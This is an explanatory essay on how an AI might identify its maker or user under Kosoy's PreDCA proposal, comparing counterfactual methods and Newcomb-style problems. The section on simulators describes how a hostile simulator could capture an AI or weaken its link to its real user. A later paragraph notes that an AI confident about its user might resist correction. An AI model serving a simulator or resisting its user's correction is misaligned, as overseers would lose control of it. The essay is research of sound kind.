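This rule follows a revised transform that Ogren (2025) presents in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. The original transform also allowed any shorter list that included the true computational universe, so it could never exclude the possibility that every program was running. As a result, an agent could never prefer that fewer programs run, a restriction called the monotonicity principle, and the destruction of the universe was always the worst outcome. Ogren's "conservative" transform starts from the longest lists and removes this restriction. It also suits the precursor test better, because a hypothesis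 can now include the claim that a program isn't running.

### The maker that the test misses

Let G be the AI, H another agent and Θ a hypothesis about the universe. Kosoy's definition is:

H is a precursor of G under Θ if H has some policy σ such that, when we suppose that H follows σ, G's program doesn't run.

We make the supposition by keeping only the measures in Θ that give probability zero to H doing anything else. If the switch decides everything and we suppose that the designer's program outputs "leave", only measures on the bottom two rows of the table remain. The machine is off in both rows, so the designer is a precursor.

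Now suppose the machine has read its log and settled on a hypothesis that contains only the top two rows. Every measure in it gives all its weight to "press". When we remove the measures that give "press" any weight, only the measure that gives zero to everything remains. Kosoy calls the result an inconsistent hypothesis and says it isn't clear what to do with it.

We could say that G doesn't run, because no weight is left on its running. Then the designer passes the test, but so does anyone else whose behaviour the hypothesis settles, even an uninvolved neighbour, because the condition is again vacuously true. If we instead require some positive weight on G's not running, nobody whose behaviour is settled can pass. Kosoy accepts that the definition would fail to detect H in this case, even though H created G according to the hypothesis.

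She calls these suppositions "hard" counterfactuals. They work when an agent considers its own future acts, because it can remain uncertain about them. We can't assume the same about somebody else's past act.

If the machine leaves the designer's act open, its hypothesis is useless for making decisions. Suppose it counts lifting its left arm as a loss of 0, lifting its right arm as a loss of 0.5 and never running as a loss of 1. On the hypothesis with all four rows, the worst case is a loss of 1 whichever arm it plans to lift, because the designer may leave the switch alone. The hypothesis therefore has no influence on what the machine does, and Kosoy describes such a hypothesis as effectively falsified. The test works on this hypothesis but fails on the one the machine would use.

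Kosoy hoped the problem might rarely matter. A hypothesis that settles whether H creates G may take so long to describe that it gets very little weight. Or H's decision may depend on how G would behave, as a predictor's does in Newcomb's problem, and then the hypothesis can be useful without settling the decision. But a log entry such as "the designer pressed the switch at nine" seems simple and independent of what the machine does later.

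### Retreating to a vaguer hypothesis

Kosoy's repair is to make the supposition in a less specific hypothesis. A coarsening of Θ allows everything that Θ allows and more. Fernandes's branchpoint proposal goes back to a time when the antecedent could still have come true, and Kosoy's "soft" counterfactual similarly goes back to a description of the world that hasn't yet ruled it out. It has three steps:

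1. Take the part of the agent's prior that consists of coarsenings of Θ.
2. Apply the supposition to that part.
3. Renormalize, so that the weights that are left add up to 1.

The prior favours simple hypotheses. In the standard construction, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight. Kosoy suggests adapting this to sets of measures by using oracle machines, where the oracle's unknown answers represent whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

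Suppose that the machine's hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe and that it has two coarsenings:

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight | If the designer presses | If the designer leaves the switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 100 bits | 16 | machine runs | not allowed |
| Switch decides | 102 bits | 4 | machine runs | machine stays off |
| Night shift steps in | 104 bits | 1 | machine runs | machine runs |

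The weights are in units of 2^−104. When we suppose that the designer leaves the switch alone, the log hypothesis loses all its weight. The other two keep their weights of 4 and 1, which become 4/5 and 1/5 when we renormalize. So the machine assigns a probability of 4/5 to staying off and 1/5 to being started by the night shift.

This improves on the hard counterfactual because the machine gets an answer without giving up its certainty, and nobody has to say in advance what would have happened. The vaguer hypotheses also don't harm its decisions, since it uses them only to find its precursors.

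However, the answer depends on a difference of two bits in description length. Description lengths vary with the language in which we write the hypotheses, so a different language could reverse their order. We also need a rule for deciding whether a borderline probability such as 4/5 is enough to make the designer a precursor. Kosoy left the treatment of such probabilities for later.

Coarsening may also lose real information about the night shift. Suppose the log includes a rota showing that the night shift starts any machine it finds switched off. A coarsening may keep the rota or drop it, and the prior, which favors short descriptions, determines how much weight each version gets. Goodman asked which facts we should hold fixed when we suppose that someone struck the match. Kosoy's method gives a non-circular answer, but it is hard to see why the facts with the shortest descriptions should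 be the ones that would still have been true.

### Which coarsenings count?

Every hypothesis has a coarsening, which we can call "anything goes", that allows any computational universe to go with any physical state. It is short because it needs a description of the possible physical states but no laws connecting them with programs. If it takes 40 bits, it gets more than a billion billion times as much weight as the two coarsenings in our table combined. Kosoy first suggested using coarsenings that are "not much more complex" than the original hypothesis, which doesn't exclude one that is much simpler.

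The effect of this on the test depends on the bridge transform. With the original transform, "anything goes" leaves open whether any given program runs. With the conservative one, every computational universe fits every physical state, so the lists differ on everything and no program runs. Ogren gives a small example of this, in which the widest hypothesis implies "absolutely no connection between computations and physics". A program can therefore run under a hypothesis but not under its coarsening. Making a hypothesis more specific never adds possibilities to the result under the original transform, but Ogren notes that it can under the conservative one.

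As a result, everyone passes the precursor test. Suppose the sleeping neighbour had sung in the night. Nearly all the weight then goes to the "anything goes" hypothesis, under which the machine's program doesn't run, so the neighbour counts as a maker. But her singing makes no difference, because under that hypothesis the program also doesn't run if she stays asleep.

We could exclude any coarsening on which G isn't running to begin with. That would remove "anything goes" but not a more selective version, "if the neighbour sleeps, everything is as the log says, and if she sings, anything goes". On this version, the machine runs if she sleeps and doesn't run if she sings. It competes with the sensible coarsening, on which she may sing or sleep and the machine runs either way.

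A physicalist prior should help here, because it penalises exceptions to the laws of physics that depend on one small event. If the description has a separate clause that fixes what the neighbour does, we get the sensible coarsening by deleting that clause, while the strange one needs an extra clause. But if her sleep instead follows from the laws and the state of the world long ago, both coarsenings have to pick her out and make an exception for her. The bits needed to pick her out cancel when we renormalise, as the tiny chance of a cosmic ray did in the case of the two bills. We are then left comparing "the laws carry on from there" with "anything goes", and the second is not obviously longer.

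### Applying the bridge transform twice

Kosoy also sketched a way to find causes without choosing a policy for H at all:

1. Apply the bridge transform to the hypothesis, to find out which programs run.
2. Keep only the facts about G, namely whether it runs and what it outputs.
3. Treat those facts as if they were the physical state, and apply the transform again.

The second pass finds the programs that affect whether and how G runs. If the switch decides everything, "G isn't running" is possible only if the designer's program outputs "leave", so that program affects G. If the night shift would have stepped in, "G runs and lifts its left arm" is possible with either "press" or "leave", so the designer's program doesn't affect G. If the hypothesis leaves open whether the neighbour sings, her program doesn't affect G in either case.

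This test distinguishes the neighbour from the designer more clearly than soft counterfactuals do. A result in the original paper on the framework also partly supports it. If step 2 keeps the facts about every program, the second pass returns exactly the programs that run, as it should. But Kosoy wasn't sure which of two ways of carrying out step 2 was right.

The double transform also has trouble with certainty. On the log hypothesis, "G runs and lifts its left arm" fits only with "press", so the designer counts as a cause. If the hypothesis also settles that the neighbour slept, the statement about G fits only with her sleeping, so she counts as a cause too. So does a program that adds 2 and 2, if the hypothesis settles that the result is 4. Kosoy acknowledges that we can speak meaningfully about whether a universe runs a program only if the hypothesis leaves the program's output open.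 When everything is settled, the hard counterfactual misses the designer and the double transform counts everyone as a cause, so the machine needs a vaguer hypothesis than the one it believes to single out its designer.

### Cats, aliens and the person in the room

Even when the precursor test works as intended, it identifies those who could have prevented the AI, most of whom played no part in making it. Soto points out that the person who pressed the button is a precursor, but so are a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens who could have invaded long ago. A colleague who sat beside the switch and did nothing also passes, since pulling the plug was one of the colleague's possible policies.

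PreDCA leaves the sorting to its classification step. For each program, the AI looks for the goal that best explains its behaviour, with a penalty for complicated goals. In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket of mixed produce. "Pick red things" is a better account of her aim than a list of the four items in order, although both fit. The AI then measures how intelligently the program pursues its goal by asking how often a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well:

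g = −log P(a random policy does at least as well).

With logarithms to base 2, a program that only one random policy in 1,024 could match has g = 10. Measuring g should separate people from most cats, but not from aliens. Kosoy suggested adding a rough model of humans from neuroscience and looking for the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI. To measure closeness, we suppose that one agent briefly acts at random and ask how much the other's observations would reveal about that action.

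By 2023, closeness had become the main criterion. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) presents a revised proposal called Physicalist Superimitation. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents, picks out its user, and infers what the user wants. It discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one, then chooses the policy that does best on average over the rest.

The user is now defined as the agent that has a short, tight causal loop with the AI early in the AI's life. If the AI wakes up in a room with someone who can read its screen while it watches them through its camera, each quickly affects what the other observes. Kosoy adds that no other agent must be in the room, or we risk an AI version of the film *The Fly*.

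This test is more practical because the AI can leave open what the person in the room does next, and doesn't have to suppose that a settled fact about the past is false. But it no longer identifies who made the machine. An engineer who built it, switched it on from another city and never spoke to it would not be its user, while a visitor who sat down at the terminal first might be.

### Could a simulator pass as the user?

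Kosoy had a further reason for wanting the AI to know its origins. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses may come to believe that it is inside a simulation run by an agent that wants to influence its actions. If that hypothesis is simple enough, the AI may end up serving the simulator. In PreDCA, the simulator would count as a precursor, since it could have declined to run the simulation. The AI would then classify the simulator as hostile and discard the hypothesis.

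One critic objected that a simulator could change the simulated world slightly so that the simulator, rather than the real user, had the tightest connection with the AI. Kosoy replied that the AI's observations will refute a simulation that doesn't match everything the AI can see. The simulation must therefore include the user and the AI responding to each other, so it can't weaken the connection between them. The critic pointed out that the AI won't know every detail of the user's brain, which might let the simulator delay the signals a little. Kosoy answered that a small delay would still leave the user close enough to qualify. She was more concerned about a simulation whose copy of the user was too crude to register as an agent, and thought the definition might have to admit "coarse-grained" agents as candidates.

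The reply about the loop is convincing as long as the AI observes its user closely. It is less convincing for the original precursor test, which depends on the AI's past. The AI has observed very little of its past, so a simulator has much more freedom to invent it.

The critic also doubted that any training procedure could block every attack, because there might be so many. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where protocols can resist a vast range of attacks, and said she hoped to turn the informal arguments into a theorem. A separate objection was that a hostile process might arise in the machinery that updates the AI's hypotheses, where no check on the hypotheses would find it. She answered that the AI should use an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the right hypothesis.

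Kosoy lists several weaknesses in PreDCA, starting with possible "major conceptual holes in the definition of precursors". She also had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, which would need input from outside computer science. Once the AI was confident it had identified its user, it would defer to them only as far as its estimate of their values required. If that estimate was wrong, the user might be unable to correct it. Kosoy thought good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce this risk.

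### Theorems and hopes

The proofs so far concern the framework. Kosoy and Appel prove basic properties of the original bridge transform for finite sets of programs and physical states. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always gives a coherent account of which programs run, that it can produce every such account, and that applying it to one of these accounts leaves the account unchanged. In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Szűcs applies the framework to quantum theory with several examples and theorems, but describes it as "still somewhat tentative".

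The precursor test, soft counterfactuals and the double transform are all proposals, and none of these results shows that an AI would find its maker. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the whole protocol "currently informal". The planned next step is a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, followed by a more realistic one. Ogren says the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory, because nobody has yet shown that a physicalist agent would learn to act well from experience.

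The case for the later version also rests on an unproved conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar beliefs. The argument is that if one agent, Alice, is watching the other, Bob, then anyone who simulates the world as Alice sees it must also simulate Bob, so Bob should take the simulation as seriously as she does. If the conjecture is right, and people reason enough like physicalist agents, the AI and its user would come to agree about the world they share, including which of its inhabitants is the user.

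## Made because of what the maker foresaw: one problem worked in every framework

Kosoy's machine has to suppose that its maker acted differently, whereas in HonoreDB's 2011 post *You're in Newcomb's Box*, you have to suppose that you do something your maker didn't expect. There are two boxes, each containing $100, and you may take both or only Box B. Omega, a wise and trustworthy being, tells you that your choice will have no consequences beyond the money, and that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only the ones he guessed would grow into people who take just Box B in this situation. His guesses were very good, though not perfect.

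Taking both boxes gets you $200 instead of $100. But when Prometheus predicted that someone would take both, he filed away their blueprint instead of creating them. If he never made mistakes, "I take both boxes" would imply "I don't exist", which you know to be false. Since he does make mistakes, you could exist and take both, but anyone who had seen only your blueprint would have thought that very unlikely.

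### You exist whatever you do

The case for taking both boxes is that you already exist and nothing you do now can change that. If you take both, Prometheus guessed wrong. One commenter on the post would take both even if an omniscient Omega had created him. If that contradicts the description of the problem, he says, the problem was paradoxical to begin with.

Other commenters changed the details to make taking one box look absurd. Suppose your mother had you because she was 99.9 per cent certain that you would support the Boston Celtics. Hating the team would not put your existence at risk. In a version proposed by Aris Katsaris, Prometheus created only people who he thought would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Katsaris would take the million.

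The main argument for taking one box is the parallel with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. Almost everyone who sees the million is someone who would leave the extra $1,000 behind. In this problem, the agent's existence takes the place of the million. HonoreDB suggests imagining that you are in Box B yourself, along with the $100, if and only if you take that box alone.

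The parallel isn't exact. With transparent boxes, someone whom the predictor expected to take both boxes still exists and sees an empty box. Nobody is in that position with Prometheus, because the people he expected to take both boxes were never born.

Another argument for taking one box is that Prometheus might make his guesses by simulating each person in enough detail that the simulation has thoughts of its own. You then can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice determines whether he creates the person. Some who favoured taking both boxes agreed that this would make a difference. The argument is good if Prometheus works that way, but Omega doesn't say that he does.

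### Counting the people who were never made

An updateless agent chooses the policy that would have been best before it learned anything, so we might expect it to take one box. One commenter defends this by warning against updating on your own existence, because nobody can ever update on not existing to balance it.

Another commenter argues that an updateless agent should still take both boxes. On this reading, the agent considers all the copies of itself that face the decision and chooses what is best for them in total. Copies that Prometheus never created don't face it, and every copy that does gets $200 by taking both boxes and $100 by taking one. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent exists whichever way the coin lands, so it has to count both branches.

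This argument treats the number of copies as fixed, although the policy affects how many there are. Suppose 1,000 blueprints share your way of making decisions, and Prometheus guesses right 99 per cent of the time:

| Policy | People he creates | Each gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 990 | $100 | $99,000 |
| Take both | 10 | $200 | $2,000 |

The total is much higher with one box, even if we give no value to existence itself. The average is higher with both. A commenter makes the same point about utilitarians: those who want to maximise total welfare should take one box, and those who want to maximise average welfare should take both. If each life is also worth v dollars to the person living it, one box has the higher total when:

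990 × (v + 100) > 10 × (v + 200), or v > −$99 approximately.

So being updateless doesn't determine whether to take both boxes until we decide how to count people who might never have existed. The commenter who defended taking both came to doubt the argument too, because the same reading of the theory seemed to imply taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

In the ordinary problem, we could watch other people play and see that those who take one box leave richer. If we watched people whom Prometheus had created, we would see those who take both boxes leave richer, with $200 each, and we would never meet the people he had filed away. One commenter concludes that the familiar argument from the success of one-boxers doesn't apply here. Another replies that watching other players was never essential, since it only illustrates what follows from the description of the problem.

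The reply works for someone whom Omega has told about the blueprints. But someone who had to learn from experience would see only that taking both boxes pays better. Similarly, a machine can't learn how often designers decide against building machines like it by surveying the machines that exist.

### Did he read a gene or follow the reasoning?

HonoreDB meant the story as a trap for people who take one box. If you should take one box because Prometheus created you to do so, perhaps you should also have as many children as possible, even by wicked means, because natural selection made us and it favours creatures with many descendants. HonoreDB asks readers to refute this argument.

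Many replied that evolution doesn't predict anything. You exist because your ancestors had children, and that remains true whether or not you have any. One commenter compared the evolutionary version to the smoking-lesion problem, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, but quitting won't prevent cancer, so someone who enjoys smoking may as well smoke. Similarly, your wish to have children may be evidence about the genes you inherited, but acting on it can't change those genes.

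The original Prometheus problem may also be like the smoking lesion, depending on how Prometheus guesses. Another commenter points out that the lesion is linked to an urge, which the smoker can feel before deciding, whereas the prediction in Newcomb's problem is linked to the decision itself. If Prometheus only checked the blueprint for a gene that makes people inclined to take one box, you can notice the inclination and take both. If he worked through the reasoning you are now going through, the case is much closer to Newcomb's problem.

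The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that so much can depend on this distinction. Heighn's *Defending Functional Decision Theory* quotes his example of a lesion that makes people tend to take one box. Another agent looks for the lesion and puts money in the box of anyone who has it. MacAskill thinks it would be arbitrary to switch from two boxes to one merely because an agent is now involved. Heighn agrees that the agent is irrelevant. Functional decision theory treats the cases differently only if the guess comes from computing the same function as your decision, and looking for a lesion doesn't compute that function. This answers the example, but we still need a general way to tell when two processes compute the same function.

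Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a version without gods. A woman is considering whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, she might well not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So it tells her to have them. Heighn illustrates the reasoning with a 99 per cent chance that she exists if the theory recommends children and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. If her life is worth $100,000 with children and $1,000,000 without, the two policies come to:

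- having children: 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000
- not having them: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Schwarz counts this against functional decision theory, because a causal decision theorist with the same father would have no children and a much better life. Heighn calls the comparison unfair, since the father's choice depends on functional decision theory and not on causal decision theory. In Heighn's revised version, the father uses whatever decision procedure his child uses. Causal decision theorists then decide against having children, but so do their fathers, so they almost certainly never exist.

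A commenter objects, "you already exist!" In the commenter's view, you could be uncertain only about how many branches of the world contain you, and whether to care about that is a matter of preference. Heighn replies that the same procedure runs first in the father, and its output there determines whether it runs again in the child. They disagree about whether the child should hold her own existence fixed when she considers what to do, and people disagree about the same question in the case of Prometheus.

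### A designer and a second laboratory

We can ask what to hold fixed in a simpler case, where the maker doesn't predict anything. A designer builds a machine with probability 0.9. If the designer declines, a second laboratory builds the same machine with probability 0.4. The machine knows these probabilities and, after reading its log, is certain that the designer built it.

| | At first | Given that the machine is running | After reading the log |
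|---|---|---|---|
| Designer builds it | 0.9 | 0.957 | 1 |
| Second laboratory builds it | 0.04 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Nobody builds it | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Would the machine be running if the designer had declined? Here are the answers from the methods in the earlier cases:

| Method | Would it be running? | What the method holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio formula | 0/0 | all the machine's certainties |
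| Material conditional | both yes and no | all the machine's certainties |
| Proof search using the material conditional | whichever answer it proves first | everything the machine can prove |
| Popper function or second-tier measure taken from the first column | 0.4 | the odds before anyone built anything |
| Popper function or second-tier measure that keeps the machine's existence | 1 | the fact that it is running |
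| Belief revision that protects "I am running" | yes | the fact that it is running |
| Intervention on the designer's choice | 0.4, if the second laboratory's plans are independent | whatever doesn't depend on that choice |
| Branchpoint just before the designer decides | 0.4 | history up to that point |
| Credal set whose members all rule out the designer's declining | anything from 0 to 1 | the certainty about the designer |
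| Hard counterfactual | nothing left to evaluate | the hypothesis taken from the log |
| Soft counterfactual, with the second chance between 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | a vaguer hypothesis |

The ratio formula and the material conditional fail for the reasons given at the start, since both add "the designer declined" to a state of belief that still includes "the designer built me". A proof search has the same problem if the machine can prove that the designer built it. The chicken rule doesn't help, because it covers only the agent's own acts.

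The two Popper functions come from using the information in different orders. If we go back to the first column and suppose that the designer declined, the remaining possibilities have probabilities 0.04 and 0.06, so the machine runs with probability 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. If we first use the fact that the machine is running, we eliminate the bottom row. Supposing that the designer declined then leaves only the second laboratory, so the probability is 0.04/0.04 = 1. Both functions assign an unconditional probability of 0 to the designer's declining, and the axioms allow either function.

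The answer of 1 is right for the indicative conditional "if the designer didn't build me, the second laboratory did". Belief revision also gives 1 if the machine ranks "nobody built me" as much less plausible than "the second laboratory built me". The detective reasoned the same way in concluding that someone else had shot Kennedy.

When evaluating the counterfactual, the machine shouldn't hold its own existence fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes the relevant reading of "had you chosen differently" as the one that holds fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. Whether the machine is running depends causally on what the designer chose, though the second laboratory's plans may be independent of that choice.

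The same rule gives a different result for Prometheus. He made his decision before you were born, so your choice of boxes has no causal effect on whether you exist. On this reading, you should hold your existence fixed and take both boxes. "I already exist" can therefore be a good premise for choosing boxes even if it is a bad one when a machine asks about its designer. A functional decision theorist will disagree about the boxes if Prometheus computed the same function as you, because supposing a different output for that function also changes Prometheus's guess.

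### When the second laboratory's plans are not independent

The figures of 0.9 and 0.4 don't determine the result of an intervention. They tell us how likely the second laboratory is to build the machine when the designer declines, but not how likely it was to be standing ready when the designer went ahead. Suppose the same funder supports both, and the possibilities were:

| | Second laboratory ready | Not ready |
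|---|---|---|
| Designer willing | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Designer unwilling | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The designer still builds with probability 0.9, and the second laboratory still steps in with probability 0.4 if the designer declines. But the machine learns from the log that the designer was willing, so the second laboratory was ready with probability 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. An intervention changes the designer's act but not the second laboratory's readiness, so the answer is 0.8. Imaging gives the same answer, provided the closest worlds keep the second laboratory's readiness the same.

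If we place the branchpoint before the funder decided, the answer is still 0.4, because the designer's declining would then suggest that the funder had lost interest. The Popper function based on the first column also gives 0.4, for the same reason. So the 0.4 in three rows of the comparison table comes from two different calculations, which agree only when the second laboratory's plans are independent of the designer's.

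Impossible worlds add nothing here, because the designer could have declined. They would matter only if the designer were a deterministic program and we had to suppose that that same program gave a different output.

### Why the other answers are wide or empty

If every measure in the machine's credal set gives probability zero to the designer declining, then conditioning on the supposition that the designer declined allows the probability that the machine would be running to be anything from 0 to 1. Adding a measure with the original figures would restore the answer of 0.4 under regular extension, which leaves out the measures that give the supposition probability zero. Natural extension would still give the full range.

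The hard counterfactual gives no answer, because the log hypothesis settles what the designer did. The soft counterfactual uses a vaguer hypothesis, which in our example puts the second laboratory's chance between 0.2 and 0.6, so its answer is that range. The machine can't narrow the range without more information about the second laboratory. We have assumed that there is only one vaguer hypothesis, so we don't have to decide how to weight several.

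### The neighbour who slept through it

The machine is as certain that the neighbour slept through the night as it is that the designer built it, and she has no influence on either laboratory. If she had sung instead, the machine would still be running, because the designer would have built it anyway.

Let's say that someone counts as a maker if the machine might not have been running had that person acted differently. The designer should count and the neighbour shouldn't. The methods give these verdicts:

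| Method | Designer counts? | Neighbour counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio formula | no verdict | no verdict |
| Material conditional | yes | yes, wrongly |
| Popper function from the original odds | yes (0.4) | yes, wrongly (0.94) |
| Popper function or belief revision that keeps "I am running" | no, wrongly | no |
| Intervention | yes | no |
| Credal set that is certain of both acts | can't rule it out | can't rule it out |
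| Hard counterfactual, if nothing left means "not running" | yes | yes, wrongly |
| Soft counterfactual that reopens only the act in question | yes | no |

The neighbour counts under the material conditional because "if she sang, I am not running" is true whenever she didn't sing. She also counts under the hard counterfactual, as we saw with the precursor test.

The original odds lead to a less obvious error. If we suppose that the neighbour sang, the Popper function uses the probabilities from before the designer decided, so it discards more than the machine's certainty about the neighbour. The probability that the machine runs is then 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.94. Because this is less than 1, the machine might not have been running, so the neighbour wrongly counts as a maker.

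We can correct this by comparing two suppositions from the same starting point. The probability that the machine runs is 0.94 whether the neighbour sings or sleeps, so her act makes no difference. It is 1 if the designer builds the machine and 0.4 if not. The same correction works for a vaguer hypothesis that leaves both acts open. If the second laboratory's chance is between 0.2 and 0.6, the probability that the machine runs is between 0.92 and 0.96 whatever the neighbour does. But comparing suppositions doesn't help when a method gives the same answer, or no answer, whenever a supposition contradicts a certainty.

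The branchpoint proposal sometimes needs the correction too. If the neighbour went to bed after the designer decided, going back to her bedtime leaves the decision in place, and the machine runs with probability 1. If she went to bed before the designer decided, the decision is open again and the probability is 0.94.

An intervention doesn't need the comparison in this case, because it changes her act and keeps the designer's. But it can still fail to identify a maker when there is a backup. Suppose the second laboratory was certain to build the machine if the designer declined. The machine would have been running either way, so the designer doesn't count as its maker under this test, even though the log correctly records that the designer built it. The rifleman's shot likewise made no difference to whether the prisoner died. To find out who built it, a machine therefore needs to trace what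 happened as well as consider what would have happened otherwise.
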